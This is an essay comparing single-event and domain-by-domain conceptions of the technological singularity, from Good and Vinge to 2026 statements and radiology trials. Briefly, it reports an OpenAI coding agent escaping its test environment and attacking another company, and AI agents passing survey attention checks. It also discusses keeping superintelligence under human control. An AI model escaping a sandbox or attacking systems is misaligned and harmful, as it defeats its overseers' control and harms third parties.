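# One Singularity or Many: Single-Event and Domain-by-Domain Conceptions of the Technological Singularity

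## What people have meant by "the singularity"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds more capable than any human's come into existence, usually as artificial intelligence (AI), and after which progress goes beyond what people can follow or predict. The word comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, the size of 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero. In physics, a singularity is the centre of a black hole, which lies behind an event horizon, a boundary that nothing inside can escape. Writers on technology have drawn on both ideas.

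Most accounts of the singularity describe one event. On the single-event conception, AI becomes superhuman in nearly all fields through one connected transition with a common cause. On the domain-by-domain conception, AI passes humans in separate fields at separate times, and these separate advances either are the singularity or happen instead of it. A domain is a field of activity, such as chess, mathematics or drug discovery, in which one can compare human and machine performance. A crossing is the point at which AI becomes better than a stated human standard in one domain.

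### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

Later writers trace the word to *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a fellow mathematician and a pioneer of computing, about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. This is Ulam's summary, although people often print it as von Neumann's own statement, and it leaves unclear which of the two men chose the word. It does not mention thinking machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity, and comes as close as one likes to every value. If Ulam meant the term strictly, it suggests unpredictability more than runaway growth, though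 a single sentence is weak evidence for that reading.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, brought machines into the idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he predicted an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People often omit that condition, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* prints the sentence without it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000.

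Good's definition requires a machine to far surpass humans in all intellectual activities. Today's usual term, superintelligence, is only a little looser. It means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. A program that outdid every living mathematician but could do nothing else would meet neither definition. Both definitions therefore require generality, but a definition cannot establish whether the many abilities it covers will arrive together.

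Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, attached the word "singularity" to Good's idea. In *Technological Singularity*, an essay first presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "awake", large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the change might take "the blink of an eye" and that its trigger would probably surprise even the researchers working on it.

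Von Neumann seemed to Vinge to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intelligence. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Anyone who calls a series of separate machine achievements a singularity has to answer this objection. Even if proofs, drugs and designs piled up faster than people could use them, Vinge would not call it a singularity unless a superhuman mind had produced them.

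Vinge also sketched a world in which the singularity doesn't happen. Hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the design work, nothing ever "wakes up", and people enjoy what looks like a golden age but is also the end of progress. His two alternatives leave out the domain-by-domain case, in which machines might take over design or mathematics long before they could do much else.

His essay also predicted gradual changes before the event. He expected automation to reach higher and higher-level jobs, a smaller and smaller elite to do the truly productive work, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. Both conceptions therefore predict that machines will take over one kind of work after another for some time, so seeing this happen is weak evidence for either.

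### Three schools

By 2007 "the singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tried to sort them out. He distinguished three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one (Yudkowsky 2007).

The accelerating change school, that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, holds that people expect the future to bring as much change as the past did, while in fact new technology speeds up the development of more technology. Its strong form claims that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. The event horizon school, Vinge's, holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that the future will differ in kind from anything before once technology improves on them. Its strong form adds that nobody can know what a smarter mind would do without being as smart,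 so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. The intelligence explosion school, which is Good's and Yudkowsky's own, holds that because intelligence makes technology, technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In its strong form, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence surges until it reaches physical limits.

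Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. If the strong event horizon claim is true, no such prediction is possible. If the strong intelligence explosion claim is true, the prediction is wrong, because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. These two claims also contradict each other, because saying that a surge will end only at physical limits is a forecast about what lies beyond the horizon.

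The schools also differ on how many singularities there might be, a question Yudkowsky did not ask. Accelerating change requires no event and is compatible with a separate date for each technology. Only the intelligence explosion school supplies a common cause for change across domains. Unpredictability is compatible with one singularity or many. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves a weaker player could not foresee, but Deep Blue was unpredictable in this way only at chess.

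### How fast, and how many

In its strong form, the intelligence explosion is both very fast and a single process, and people often conflate the two properties. Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI the takeoff, and they argue mainly about how long it will last. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

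The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that can be checked against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve growth of about 19 per cent a year over four years, whereas world output has lately grown by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output had doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though output estimates for those periods are rough. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

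Some people in the field dislike the vocabulary. The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Astral Codex Ten compares gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep, and then introduces a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. The model predicts about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

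These all measure how fast change happens, not how many separate changes there are. Because world output is a total, it could double in four years if one general technology raised output in every industry, or if several industries happened to take off separately at around the same time. A transition would be single if it had a common cause, so that whatever led AI to surpass people in one domain soon led it to surpass them in the rest.

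A transition can be single in this sense without being sudden. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that progress is "one smooth curve". He gave a staggered timetable, with agents doing real cognitive work in 2025, systems with novel insights probably in 2026, and robots at work in the physical world perhaps in 2027. Feedback linked these advances. AI was already helping to build better AI, which he called a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement (AI doing the research that produces its more capable successors). Profits were paying for more infrastructure, and robots would in time build robots. Christiano's slow takeoff is also a single, gradual transition, since it is a takeoff of AI in general.

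Crossings in separate domains can also be sudden. In July 2026, *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, listed the events that had just moved Elon Musk to declare that humanity was in the singularity. In April the AI company Anthropic announced that its project to find unknown security flaws in software had found many. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. In July a counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, and an OpenAI coding agent escaped its test environment and attacked another company. Each event was abrupt, and none brought a comparable jump in, say, medicine. But these are individual results and incidents, and one result does not establish that AI has passed a stated human standard across a field. A defender of the single-event conception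 can also cite them as support, because similar models were behind them.

Medicine may change more slowly than other fields because new drugs still have to be tested in patients, even when AI designs them quickly. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that in September Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a trial of rentosertib, a lung drug it created with generative AI. The company expects to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks.

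| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| One connected transition | Vinge's runaway; the strong intelligence explosion of Yudkowsky | The "gentle" singularity of Altman; Christiano's slow takeoff |
| Many separate crossings | Abrupt jumps in single domains at different dates, as perhaps in mathematics and hacking in 2026 | Domains pass the human standard one at a time, each over years, as drug development might |

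### The word in 2026

In January, Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, said that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he explained as a point of no return similar to an event horizon (LaPresse, 2026). By early February he was calling a social network for AI agents the beginning of the singularity, according to *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026).

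Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was more careful. He closed Google's developer conference on 19 May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity", which implies that the singularity is still ahead. He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that the choice had followed some debate. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis put artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, four years away or less. In June, in a conversation that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) co-hosted, he said that in ten years' time people would recognise this period as the foothills.

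Altman has given different accounts of whether the singularity has arrived. In 2025 he wrote that "we are past the event horizon". In July 2026, days after the OpenAI agent's attack, he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". In December he said on another podcast that humanity was "on the eve" of it. The 2025 and December statements are compatible, because anything falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon before it reaches the singularity at the centre, but the July statement is inconsistent with the December one.

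Reporters supplied the definitions that the speakers had left out, but their definitions differed. For Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, the singularity is AI that surpasses humans. In ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), it is technology that can improve itself, and for Sanders it is progress so rapid that it escapes human control and comprehension. Whether Altman was right in July depends on the definition. By the self-improvement definition he was early, since Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* noted in August that people still chose the research goals, validated the results and ran the computing infrastructure. In the same article, Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", which does not commit him to a threshold. By November the word was familiar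 enough for Fortune to title a package "Welcome to the Singularity". One article in it, *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), collects six people's views on machine values, brain implants and consciousness but does not define the singularity.

Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that a gradual singularity changes what counts as evidence. Kurzweil's version contains an unmistakable break, but in Altman's, daily life still seems normal while the change is under way, so people can count each new capability as another sign that the singularity has come. It is hard to say what observation would count against this claim.

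Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, gave the bluntest reply to Altman and Musk. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he complained that none of the executives had defined the term. This is slightly unfair to Musk, who had offered the metaphor of an event horizon, though it gives no way to check whether the singularity has arrived. Marcus then tried several definitions himself. He argued that growth is not yet beyond human control, because people can still switch the machines off and a human at OpenAI had launched the test that led to the attack. He considered merging with computers, Kurzweil's definition, plainly some way off. For Good's definition, he used ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, all of which an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his count, AI could do no more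 than two of them in the summer of 2026.

Marcus thought "foothills" was the safer word. He doubted there would ever be "a single magic moment" that later generations would call the singularity, because "intelligence is multidimensional" and progress along some dimensions can leave others behind. Musk had argued from nearly the same premise. "AI is already superhuman at many things," Axios quotes him as saying. "We are in the Singularity." Neither man disputes that machines are far ahead in some domains and behind in others. Musk thinks the domains already passed are enough to use the term, while Marcus, like Good, would wait until machines have passed the rest.

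## The domain-by-domain conception and its proponents

Musk and Marcus disagreed about what to call the same uneven record. Proponents of the domain-by-domain conception disagree among themselves about more than terminology. Their conception combines four claims, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

### Four separable claims

The least controversial claim is the descriptive one that AI passes the human standard at different times in different fields, such as chess in one decade and some other field much later. Hardly anyone disputes this, and Vinge allowed for it in his own forecast.

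A stronger claim is that domains are only loosely connected, so progress in one does little to cause progress in another. This contradicts the single-event conception, which requires a common cause. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology and the founding executive editor of *Wired*, comes closest to making this claim in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog, The Technium. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur, and Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and investor, reject it in *Solve Everything* (2026), even though they give each group of fields its own date.

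Jonathan Robinson of the research company CloudResearch claims in *The Singularity Is Not an Event* that the word "singularity" should apply to each crossing, or to the whole series of them. A similar usage predates today's AI. Wood (2023) explains in *The Singularity* that Singularity University has offered courses since 2008 in which the word means little more than the rapid disruption that follows when a new technology, such as digital photography, becomes more useful than an old one. But digital cameras aren't intelligent, and by this definition there have been many singularities throughout history. Restricting the word to cases where AI overtakes people avoids that problem but remains open to Vinge's objection that riches without a superhuman mind are only a glut.

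Finally, some writers advise builders to aim at separate domains rather than at one system that does everything. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, gives this advice in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), as do Belova, Kansal and colleagues in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026). K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a partial version of it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). The advice presupposes that builders have a choice. They would have none if domains were unconnected by nature, because superhuman AI would then arrive piecemeal whatever anyone intended, or if skill in one domain always brought skill in the rest, because nobody could then confine a powerful system to medicine.

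| | Are crossings staggered? | Are domains loosely connected? | Is each crossing a singularity? | Should builders aim at separate domains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Takes no position |
| Kelly | Yes | Mostly | No, the singularity is a myth | Expects it more than he urges it |
| Diamandis and Wissner-Gross | Yes, on a schedule | No | No, there is one singularity to direct | Yes, one hard target at a time |
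| Drexler | Yes | No, AI research speeds up all of them | No | Partly |
| Suleyman | Yes | Only if builders keep them apart | No | Yes, for safety |
| Belova and colleagues | Yes, mathematics and coding lead | Largely | Not discussed | Yes, for depth and lower energy use |

### Robinson's rolling frontier

Robinson begins with people's habit of raising the standard once a machine has met it. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people decided that chess was a special case because it has fixed rules. When another beat a Go champion in 2016, they said that Go was still a board game. He concludes that the singularity is "a rolling frontier, crossed one domain at a time", and that it has been under way for decades. He also lists the detection of certain cancers in medical images (about 2020) and protein folding (about 2023) as domains already crossed, with survey-taking, legal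 research, scientific hypotheses and creative writing still to come.

Near the end of the essay he dates protein folding to 2020 instead. That date is better, because DeepMind's AlphaFold decisively won the field's main prediction contest that year. The slip is small, but anyone who replaces one date with many has to be able to say when each crossing happened, which depends on what counts as a crossing.

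The essay also leaves it unclear whether the domains share a cause. Experts said each domain required something machines lacked, such as intuition, and they were wrong each time. Robinson infers that the remaining domains are "simply earlier on the same curve". But his list contains only domains that AI has already crossed, so it can't establish that AI will cross the rest. And if every domain is on the same curve, the domains must share a cause, which is what the single-event conception holds. His two oldest examples fit better with the domains being only loosely connected. Deep Blue won by searching chess positions very fast and could not play Go. Go took another 19 years and a different method, based on neural networks.

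His most original idea is that people can push the frontier back by design. An AI agent can already fill in a multiple-choice survey reasonably well. To make this harder, a researcher can add open questions with follow-ups, then voice, then video. The researcher can also record mouse movements and keystroke timing, or have respondents wear a motion sensor that confirms a person is physically there. Robinson calls this a deferral because he expects AI to imitate all of these eventually. He reports that a current detection system scores people near 0 and autonomous bots near 1, with a gap of 0.54 between the two groups, so a cut-off at 0.5 misclassifies none of them. He gives no sample size. CloudResearch, which published the essay, works on detecting AI respondents, so it gains if readers believe that detection works today and will need constant improvement. Robinson also cites a study in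 which AI agents got past conventional attention checks 99.8 per cent of the time.

These figures measure whether a machine can pass for a person, which is different from being better than one. A motion sensor adds a new requirement, a body, without making the questions harder to answer. Anyone can postpone a crossing indefinitely by adding requirements, which is close to what Robinson accuses people of doing when they decided that chess no longer counted.

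Robinson thinks AI may never cross the threshold in a few domains, because people there value the fact that a human did the work. He cites nine experiments with more than 6,200 participants, who rated identical supportive messages as more caring when they believed a person had written them. He assumes that people will increasingly know when they are talking to an AI, but in his account of surveys he predicts that AI will become steadily harder to tell from a person.

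### Kelly's many kinds of intelligence

Robinson assumes that intelligence is a collection of abilities rather than a single quantity, as Kelly had argued in 2017. Kelly pointed out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns. A calculator beats people at arithmetic and a search engine beats them at recall, but we don't call Google superhuman, because we do many other things better. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

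Kelly also argued that every engineering design involves trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly expected a variety of new kinds of mind instead of an intelligence explosion, "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion". He allowed that he could be wrong, and put the chance of some kind of AI singularity above zero.

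The computer scientist Ed Felten answered him in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing centre field in baseball takes several separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, and so is the better player. In general, if A is at least as good as B on every dimension and better on at least one, then A is ahead of B, however many dimensions there are and however one weights them. The fact that some pairs, such as a squirrel and a person, can't be ranked this way doesn't mean that no pair can.

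The argument from trade-offs has a similar gap. A general machine might lose to specialised machines in every field and still beat every human in every field, and Felten noted that superintelligence only has to outperform humans. He still forecast a domain-by-domain transition, writing that if machine intelligence remains a bundle of separate abilities, machines will pass humans gradually, in more and more dimensions. He thought they would almost certainly pass humans eventually. Felten therefore accepted that machines will pass humans at different times in different domains, but rejected Kelly's conclusion that no machine will ever be ahead overall.

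Kelly's view has since changed. In *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), he divides human-like intelligence into three main parts: reasoning from knowledge, a sense of how the physical world behaves, and continuous learning from experience. He judged in February 2026 that language models already greatly exceeded people in the first and that AI had made a start on the second. He thought AI could not yet hold down a real job because it lacked the third.

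Kelly still expects AI to surpass people in different domains at different times, but his current view gives less support than his 2017 one to the idea that these crossings are only loosely connected. He says a single language model can now "deliver a whole country of PhD experts", so one general machine has surpassed people in many academic subjects together. He also expects the next sudden jump in AI to come when someone solves continuous learning. Many jobs depend on continuous learning, so this advance could produce many crossings at about the same time, though Kelly hasn't drawn this conclusion. In October 2026, according to RSS Parrot's *The Technium*, a feed of his blog, he still thought "one huge AI in the sky" less likely than a world in which most AI is invisible.

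### A timetable for every field

Diamandis and Wissner-Gross propose a timetable for different fields to cross the threshold at different times. They argue that a shortage of expert attention holds back most fields, and that AI is turning expert thought into a commodity whose price is falling towards that of electricity. They expect that people will then be able to solve a field by applying computing power to it, but only after they have prepared the field for this.

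A six-stage scale, from L0 to L5, describes that condition. At L0, called "The Muddle", nobody agrees on the rules or even on what the problem is. A chapter summary by RDCO gives the middle stages: at L1 people can measure results, at L2 they can repeat them by following standard procedures, at L3 AI handles 80 per cent of the routine work, and at L4 customers buy outcomes instead of effort. At L5 the field is "solved", which means that it is limited only by computing power, not talent, and the service is as dull and dependable as tap water. In dermatology, for example, L1 might be an agreed way to score diagnoses, and L4 a clinic that charges only for correct ones.

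A "targeting system" is supposed to move a field up the scale by setting a goal that nobody has yet reached and attaching money to it, whereas an ordinary benchmark records who is ahead. The measure has to be easy to read and resistant to cheating, and somebody has to pay for results. The method resembles the XPRIZE competitions, founded by Diamandis, which offer large prizes for stated technical feats. RDCO singles out the rule that people should automate the evaluation before the work. Once the target exists, the argument goes, investors and AI developers will pursue it without further direction, and the profits from one solved field will pay for work on the next.

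The schedule puts mathematics, code and physics first, in 2026 and 2027. Chemistry, materials science and biology follow from 2028 to 2031, after researchers build a "virtual cell", a computer model of a living cell. Energy, climate, food and infrastructure come last, from 2032 to 2035.

Although the dates are spread over a decade, the domains in this scheme are tightly connected. In *Physical Superintelligence*, Wissner-Gross writes that the key insight is that "the domains are not independent". Solving mathematics makes it possible to solve physics, which in turn makes it possible to solve materials science and then fusion power. The crossings come at different times because each field depends on the one before it. The domains also share a general cause. According to *What Peter Diamandis Meant When He Said AI Will Solve Everything*, Diamandis expects artificial general intelligence to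 solve mathematics first, then the sciences, then engineering. His view is therefore closer to Altman's "gentle" singularity, a single transition spread over years, than to Kelly's scattering of minds.

Kelly had already made the natural objection to such a timetable in 2017. He called the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". As he wrote on The Technium, experiments on living things take calendar time because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and researchers have to check what it leaves out against real cells, which still grow at their usual speed. This is a serious problem for a schedule that allows four years for chemistry, materials science and biology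 together. The objection also makes it odd that the first phase treats physics, like mathematics, as a matter of pure information. Wissner-Gross's *Physical Superintelligence* puts physics after mathematics and code.

The step from L0 to L1 may also be harder than it appears on the scale. In climate and food policy, people often disagree about what to aim for and who should pay, and a better measuring instrument doesn't settle those disagreements. If they adopt a measure too early, AI will optimize for it whether or not it captures what they wanted.

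Much of *Solve Everything* is promotion that a reader can set aside without losing the argument. The prologue offers, as an extrapolation, a story in which a student in 2026 designs a guidance system in four hours for the price of a pizza. In 2024, the same project would have taken a government laboratory three years and cost 50 million dollars. *Solve Everything* also claims that the exponential curve of progress has "snapped" and that we now live "in the vertical asymptote", but an exponential curve has no vertical asymptote, because it is finite at every date. The warning that only about 18 months remain to shape the coming century gives readers a reason to hurry, but it isn't evidence for the schedule.

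Wissner-Gross also has a financial interest. He founded Physical Superintelligence, a company that builds AI to do physics, and he describes physics as the domino that must fall before any later one can. He discloses that he sits on the company's board and has a stake in it. Its backers include 021T, which his biographical page, *Dr. Alexander D. Wissner-Gross*, lists as one of his investment vehicles. Semafor's *Startup launches AI physics lab to maximize data center efficiency* (2026) reports that the company launched in September with 58 million dollars and that one of its early projects is to improve cooling and power in data centres.

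The argument could still be right, and apart from the promotion it contains two claims that people can check. The first is that fields are solved in the order in which people can measure success in them. The second is that solving an early field speeds up the later ones. A breakthrough in mathematics supports this second claim only if it also shortens work in physics or chemistry. At the end of 2026 only the first phase is under way, so the dates for biology and climate are based on reasoning alone.

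### Drexler's services

Seven years earlier, Drexler had proposed a model that combined separate products with a shared cause, Comprehensive AI Services. It starts from the tasks AI systems perform, which he calls services. Developing AI is itself a collection of tasks, such as designing, training and testing systems. As AI takes over these tasks, AI technology improves faster, and the improved technology automates more of them. This loop runs through many specialised tools guided by people, and no machine has to rewrite itself.

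Drexler argues that a set of narrow services could amount to general intelligence because one of the services is creating new ones. If the collection can't yet do something, it can develop a system that can. The collection as a whole is then general even if no single service is. In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) says that the "comprehensive" in CAIS serves the same purpose as the "general" in AGI.

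He also separates learning from competence. The person who translates a language is the one who learned it, but in AI a development process can do the learning and deliver a product that only translates. In *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a superhuman Google Translate that knows hundreds of languages and handles multilingual puns. It would still be a translation app, with no wish to take over the world or even to get better at translating.

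Drexler, whom some cite in support of the domain-by-domain conception, shares a lot with Good. He titled a chapter "R&D automation provides the most direct path to an intelligence explosion", but he rejects the idea that one self-improving agent has to drive the explosion. If automated research speeds up the development of every service, then translation, drug design and engineering might all pass the human standard within a short period, as separate products with the same cause.

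The obvious objection is that AI has since become less specialised. One language model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions, and companies build separate products on top of it. Drexler could fairly reply that these products are still services and that the model is a component. But the products are then separate only in how they are packaged, and an improvement to the model reaches all of them at once.

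Drexler also held that general agents offer no compelling value, since a collection of services could do the same work. But an open-ended agent would be very valuable to someone who wants a machine to earn money with hardly any supervision. The slides call the framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so Drexler can say that people ought not to build such agents. A forecast based on that advice, though, comes true only if builders follow it.

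### Separate domains by choice

Suleyman mainly offers advice, and he does not deny that a single superintelligence is possible. He describes a system that could learn how to learn, keep improving and go far beyond people "across all conceivable activities", and he says no one he has met has a reassuring answer to how we would keep it safe. In November 2025 he announced an alternative, "humanist superintelligence", along with a new team at Microsoft. He means systems that work on particular problems, have limited autonomy and stay under human control. He expects a series of domain-specific superintelligences to be easier to contain than one general system. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), an article for Project Syndicate, he says that the aim "must forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity".

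Suleyman's main example is medicine. *The New England Journal of Medicine* regularly prints difficult cases for readers to diagnose. Suleyman reports that Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, solved 85 per cent of them, while human doctors solve about 20 per cent at most and order many more expensive tests. The comparison covers unusually hard written cases, not ordinary practice. It also supports domain-specific AI less than it seems to, because MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that leads general-purpose language models through the steps of a diagnosis. Its medical skill comes largely from those models, which can also be used for many other tasks.

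The plan isn't consistently domain-specific either. Suleyman writes only that the systems "tend towards the domain specific", and the first application he lists is a general-purpose one, an AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, get things done and feel supported. He says that Microsoft rejects the idea of a race to artificial general intelligence, but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the announcement as an attempt to catch up in that race.

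Competition is the larger difficulty. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. A company that does this may fall behind one that doesn't. Suleyman concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster, and that preventing this would take coordination among companies and governments. If one company's restraint only changes who builds the general system, the single event still happens.

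Belova and colleagues at Princeton University give similar advice in a March 2026 paper, but for different reasons. They are concerned about the energy that very large models consume and about what they see as shallow reasoning. They argue that language models reason deeply only in domains such as mathematics and coding, where people had already worked out rigorous abstractions, and that this skill does not extend well to fields without them. They therefore propose building the abstractions first. For medicine, this could be a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which drug acts on which protein. A program uses the graph to generate training problems that each require combining several facts, and a small model learns from them. The model might have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

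Many specialists of this kind would form a "society". If asked to evaluate a new drug, for example, a small general model would split the question, send the parts to a legal specialist and a biochemical one, and help reconcile their answers. Only the specialists needed for a question would run, which would save energy, and an organisation could replace one without retraining the rest.

If the society worked as planned, it would be hard to distinguish from what it is meant to replace. Belova and colleagues expect it to approach the breadth of artificial general intelligence as people add specialists, and perhaps to outperform large general models in every domain. If it did, anyone who counts the society as one intellect would have to call it a superintelligence in the ordinary sense.

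The specialists also depend on the quality of the abstractions. The paper's examples of success include AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad problems by combining a learned model with a program that makes strict deductions from the exact rules of geometry. A medical knowledge graph can record what researchers believe about a drug, but it can't guarantee that a diagnosis is right. The method is therefore hardest to apply in medicine and law, where a specialist would add the most, and easiest in mathematics and coding, where the group concedes that general models already reason well.

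## What counts as a domain, and as superhuman in it

Before anyone can say that AI has surpassed people in medicine, they have to decide what belongs to medicine and which people to compare AI with. The domain-by-domain conception depends on these decisions more than the single-event conception does, because it gives each domain its own date, and each date needs its own definition.

### Where a domain begins and ends

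Breast screening is a good test case because the evidence is unusually strong. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* on a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, a program marked suspicious areas and scored each scan for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two read it. AI-supported screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent for standard screening. Both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

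If the domain is finding tumours on mammograms, this is good evidence that a crossing is close or has already happened. Radiology is a wider domain, since radiologists also read many other kinds of scan and advise the doctors who ordered them. Medicine is wider still, and the trial provides almost no evidence about it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* distinguishes perceptual tasks, where a program flags something in an image, from open-ended reasoning, where a doctor turns a patient's story into a diagnosis and a plan. The strongest evidence that AI helps comes from two perceptual tasks, breast screening and colonoscopy.

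One can also narrow the domain. In the Swedish trial, AI improved the detection of invasive cancers but not of in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Someone can therefore get an earlier date by choosing "finding invasive breast cancer" as the domain instead of "diagnosis". The choice of measure matters too. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which turn up between screenings because screening missed them or because they grew quickly. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By that measure, Gommers and colleagues showed that AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening, but not that it was better.

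A determined person can reach almost any verdict on whether AI is superhuman in a domain by choosing where to draw the domain's boundary. It helps to fix the boundary before seeing the results, and to use units that exist for some other reason, such as a licensed profession. Anyone who says that AI has surpassed radiologists then has to include everything radiologists do. Chess and Go appear on many lists of domains where AI has surpassed humans, perhaps because their rules settle what belongs to the game. But the rules don't settle which human the machine has to beat.

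### Which humans

The "human level" of accuracy on mammograms depends on how many radiologists read each scan. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of Danish records, the first radiologist to read a scan caught 63.7 per cent of cancers, while two radiologists, with a procedure for settling disagreements, caught 73.9 per cent. A program that caught 70 per cent at the same rate of false alarms would be superhuman compared with one radiologist but subhuman compared with two.

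Real programs are in roughly this position. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a program working alone caught 68.3 per cent of cancers and the first radiologist caught 68.6 per cent, when both cleared the same share of healthy women. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a comparison in which another program did better than 61 per cent of 101 radiologists, which puts it above the median radiologist but below the best.

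The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that compared AI alone with a pair of radiologists. The AI found 0.98 times as many cancers as the pair, and one radiologist working with AI found 1.04 times as many. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence that the mixed team is better. The Swedish result also comes from a mixed team. Radiologists read every scan in both groups, so it can't establish that AI alone outperforms them.

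Chess has already passed through this stage. Deep Blue lost a six-game match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by a single point. One point over six games is weak evidence of superiority, and Kasparov thought the contest lasted a decade. In a passage reproduced in *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess* (2010), he wrote that matches before 1994 and after 2004 held little interest because the computers "quickly went from too weak to too strong".

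Even then, people were useful in chess. In 1998 Kasparov had introduced a form of the game in which each player consults a computer, and from 2005 to 2008 "freestyle" tournaments allowed any mixture of people and machines. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that the mixed teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best humans and the best machines. Two American amateurs with three computers won the 2005 event. Kasparov, in the essay quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*, credited their skill at directing the machines, which made up for their opponents' better understanding of chess and stronger hardware.

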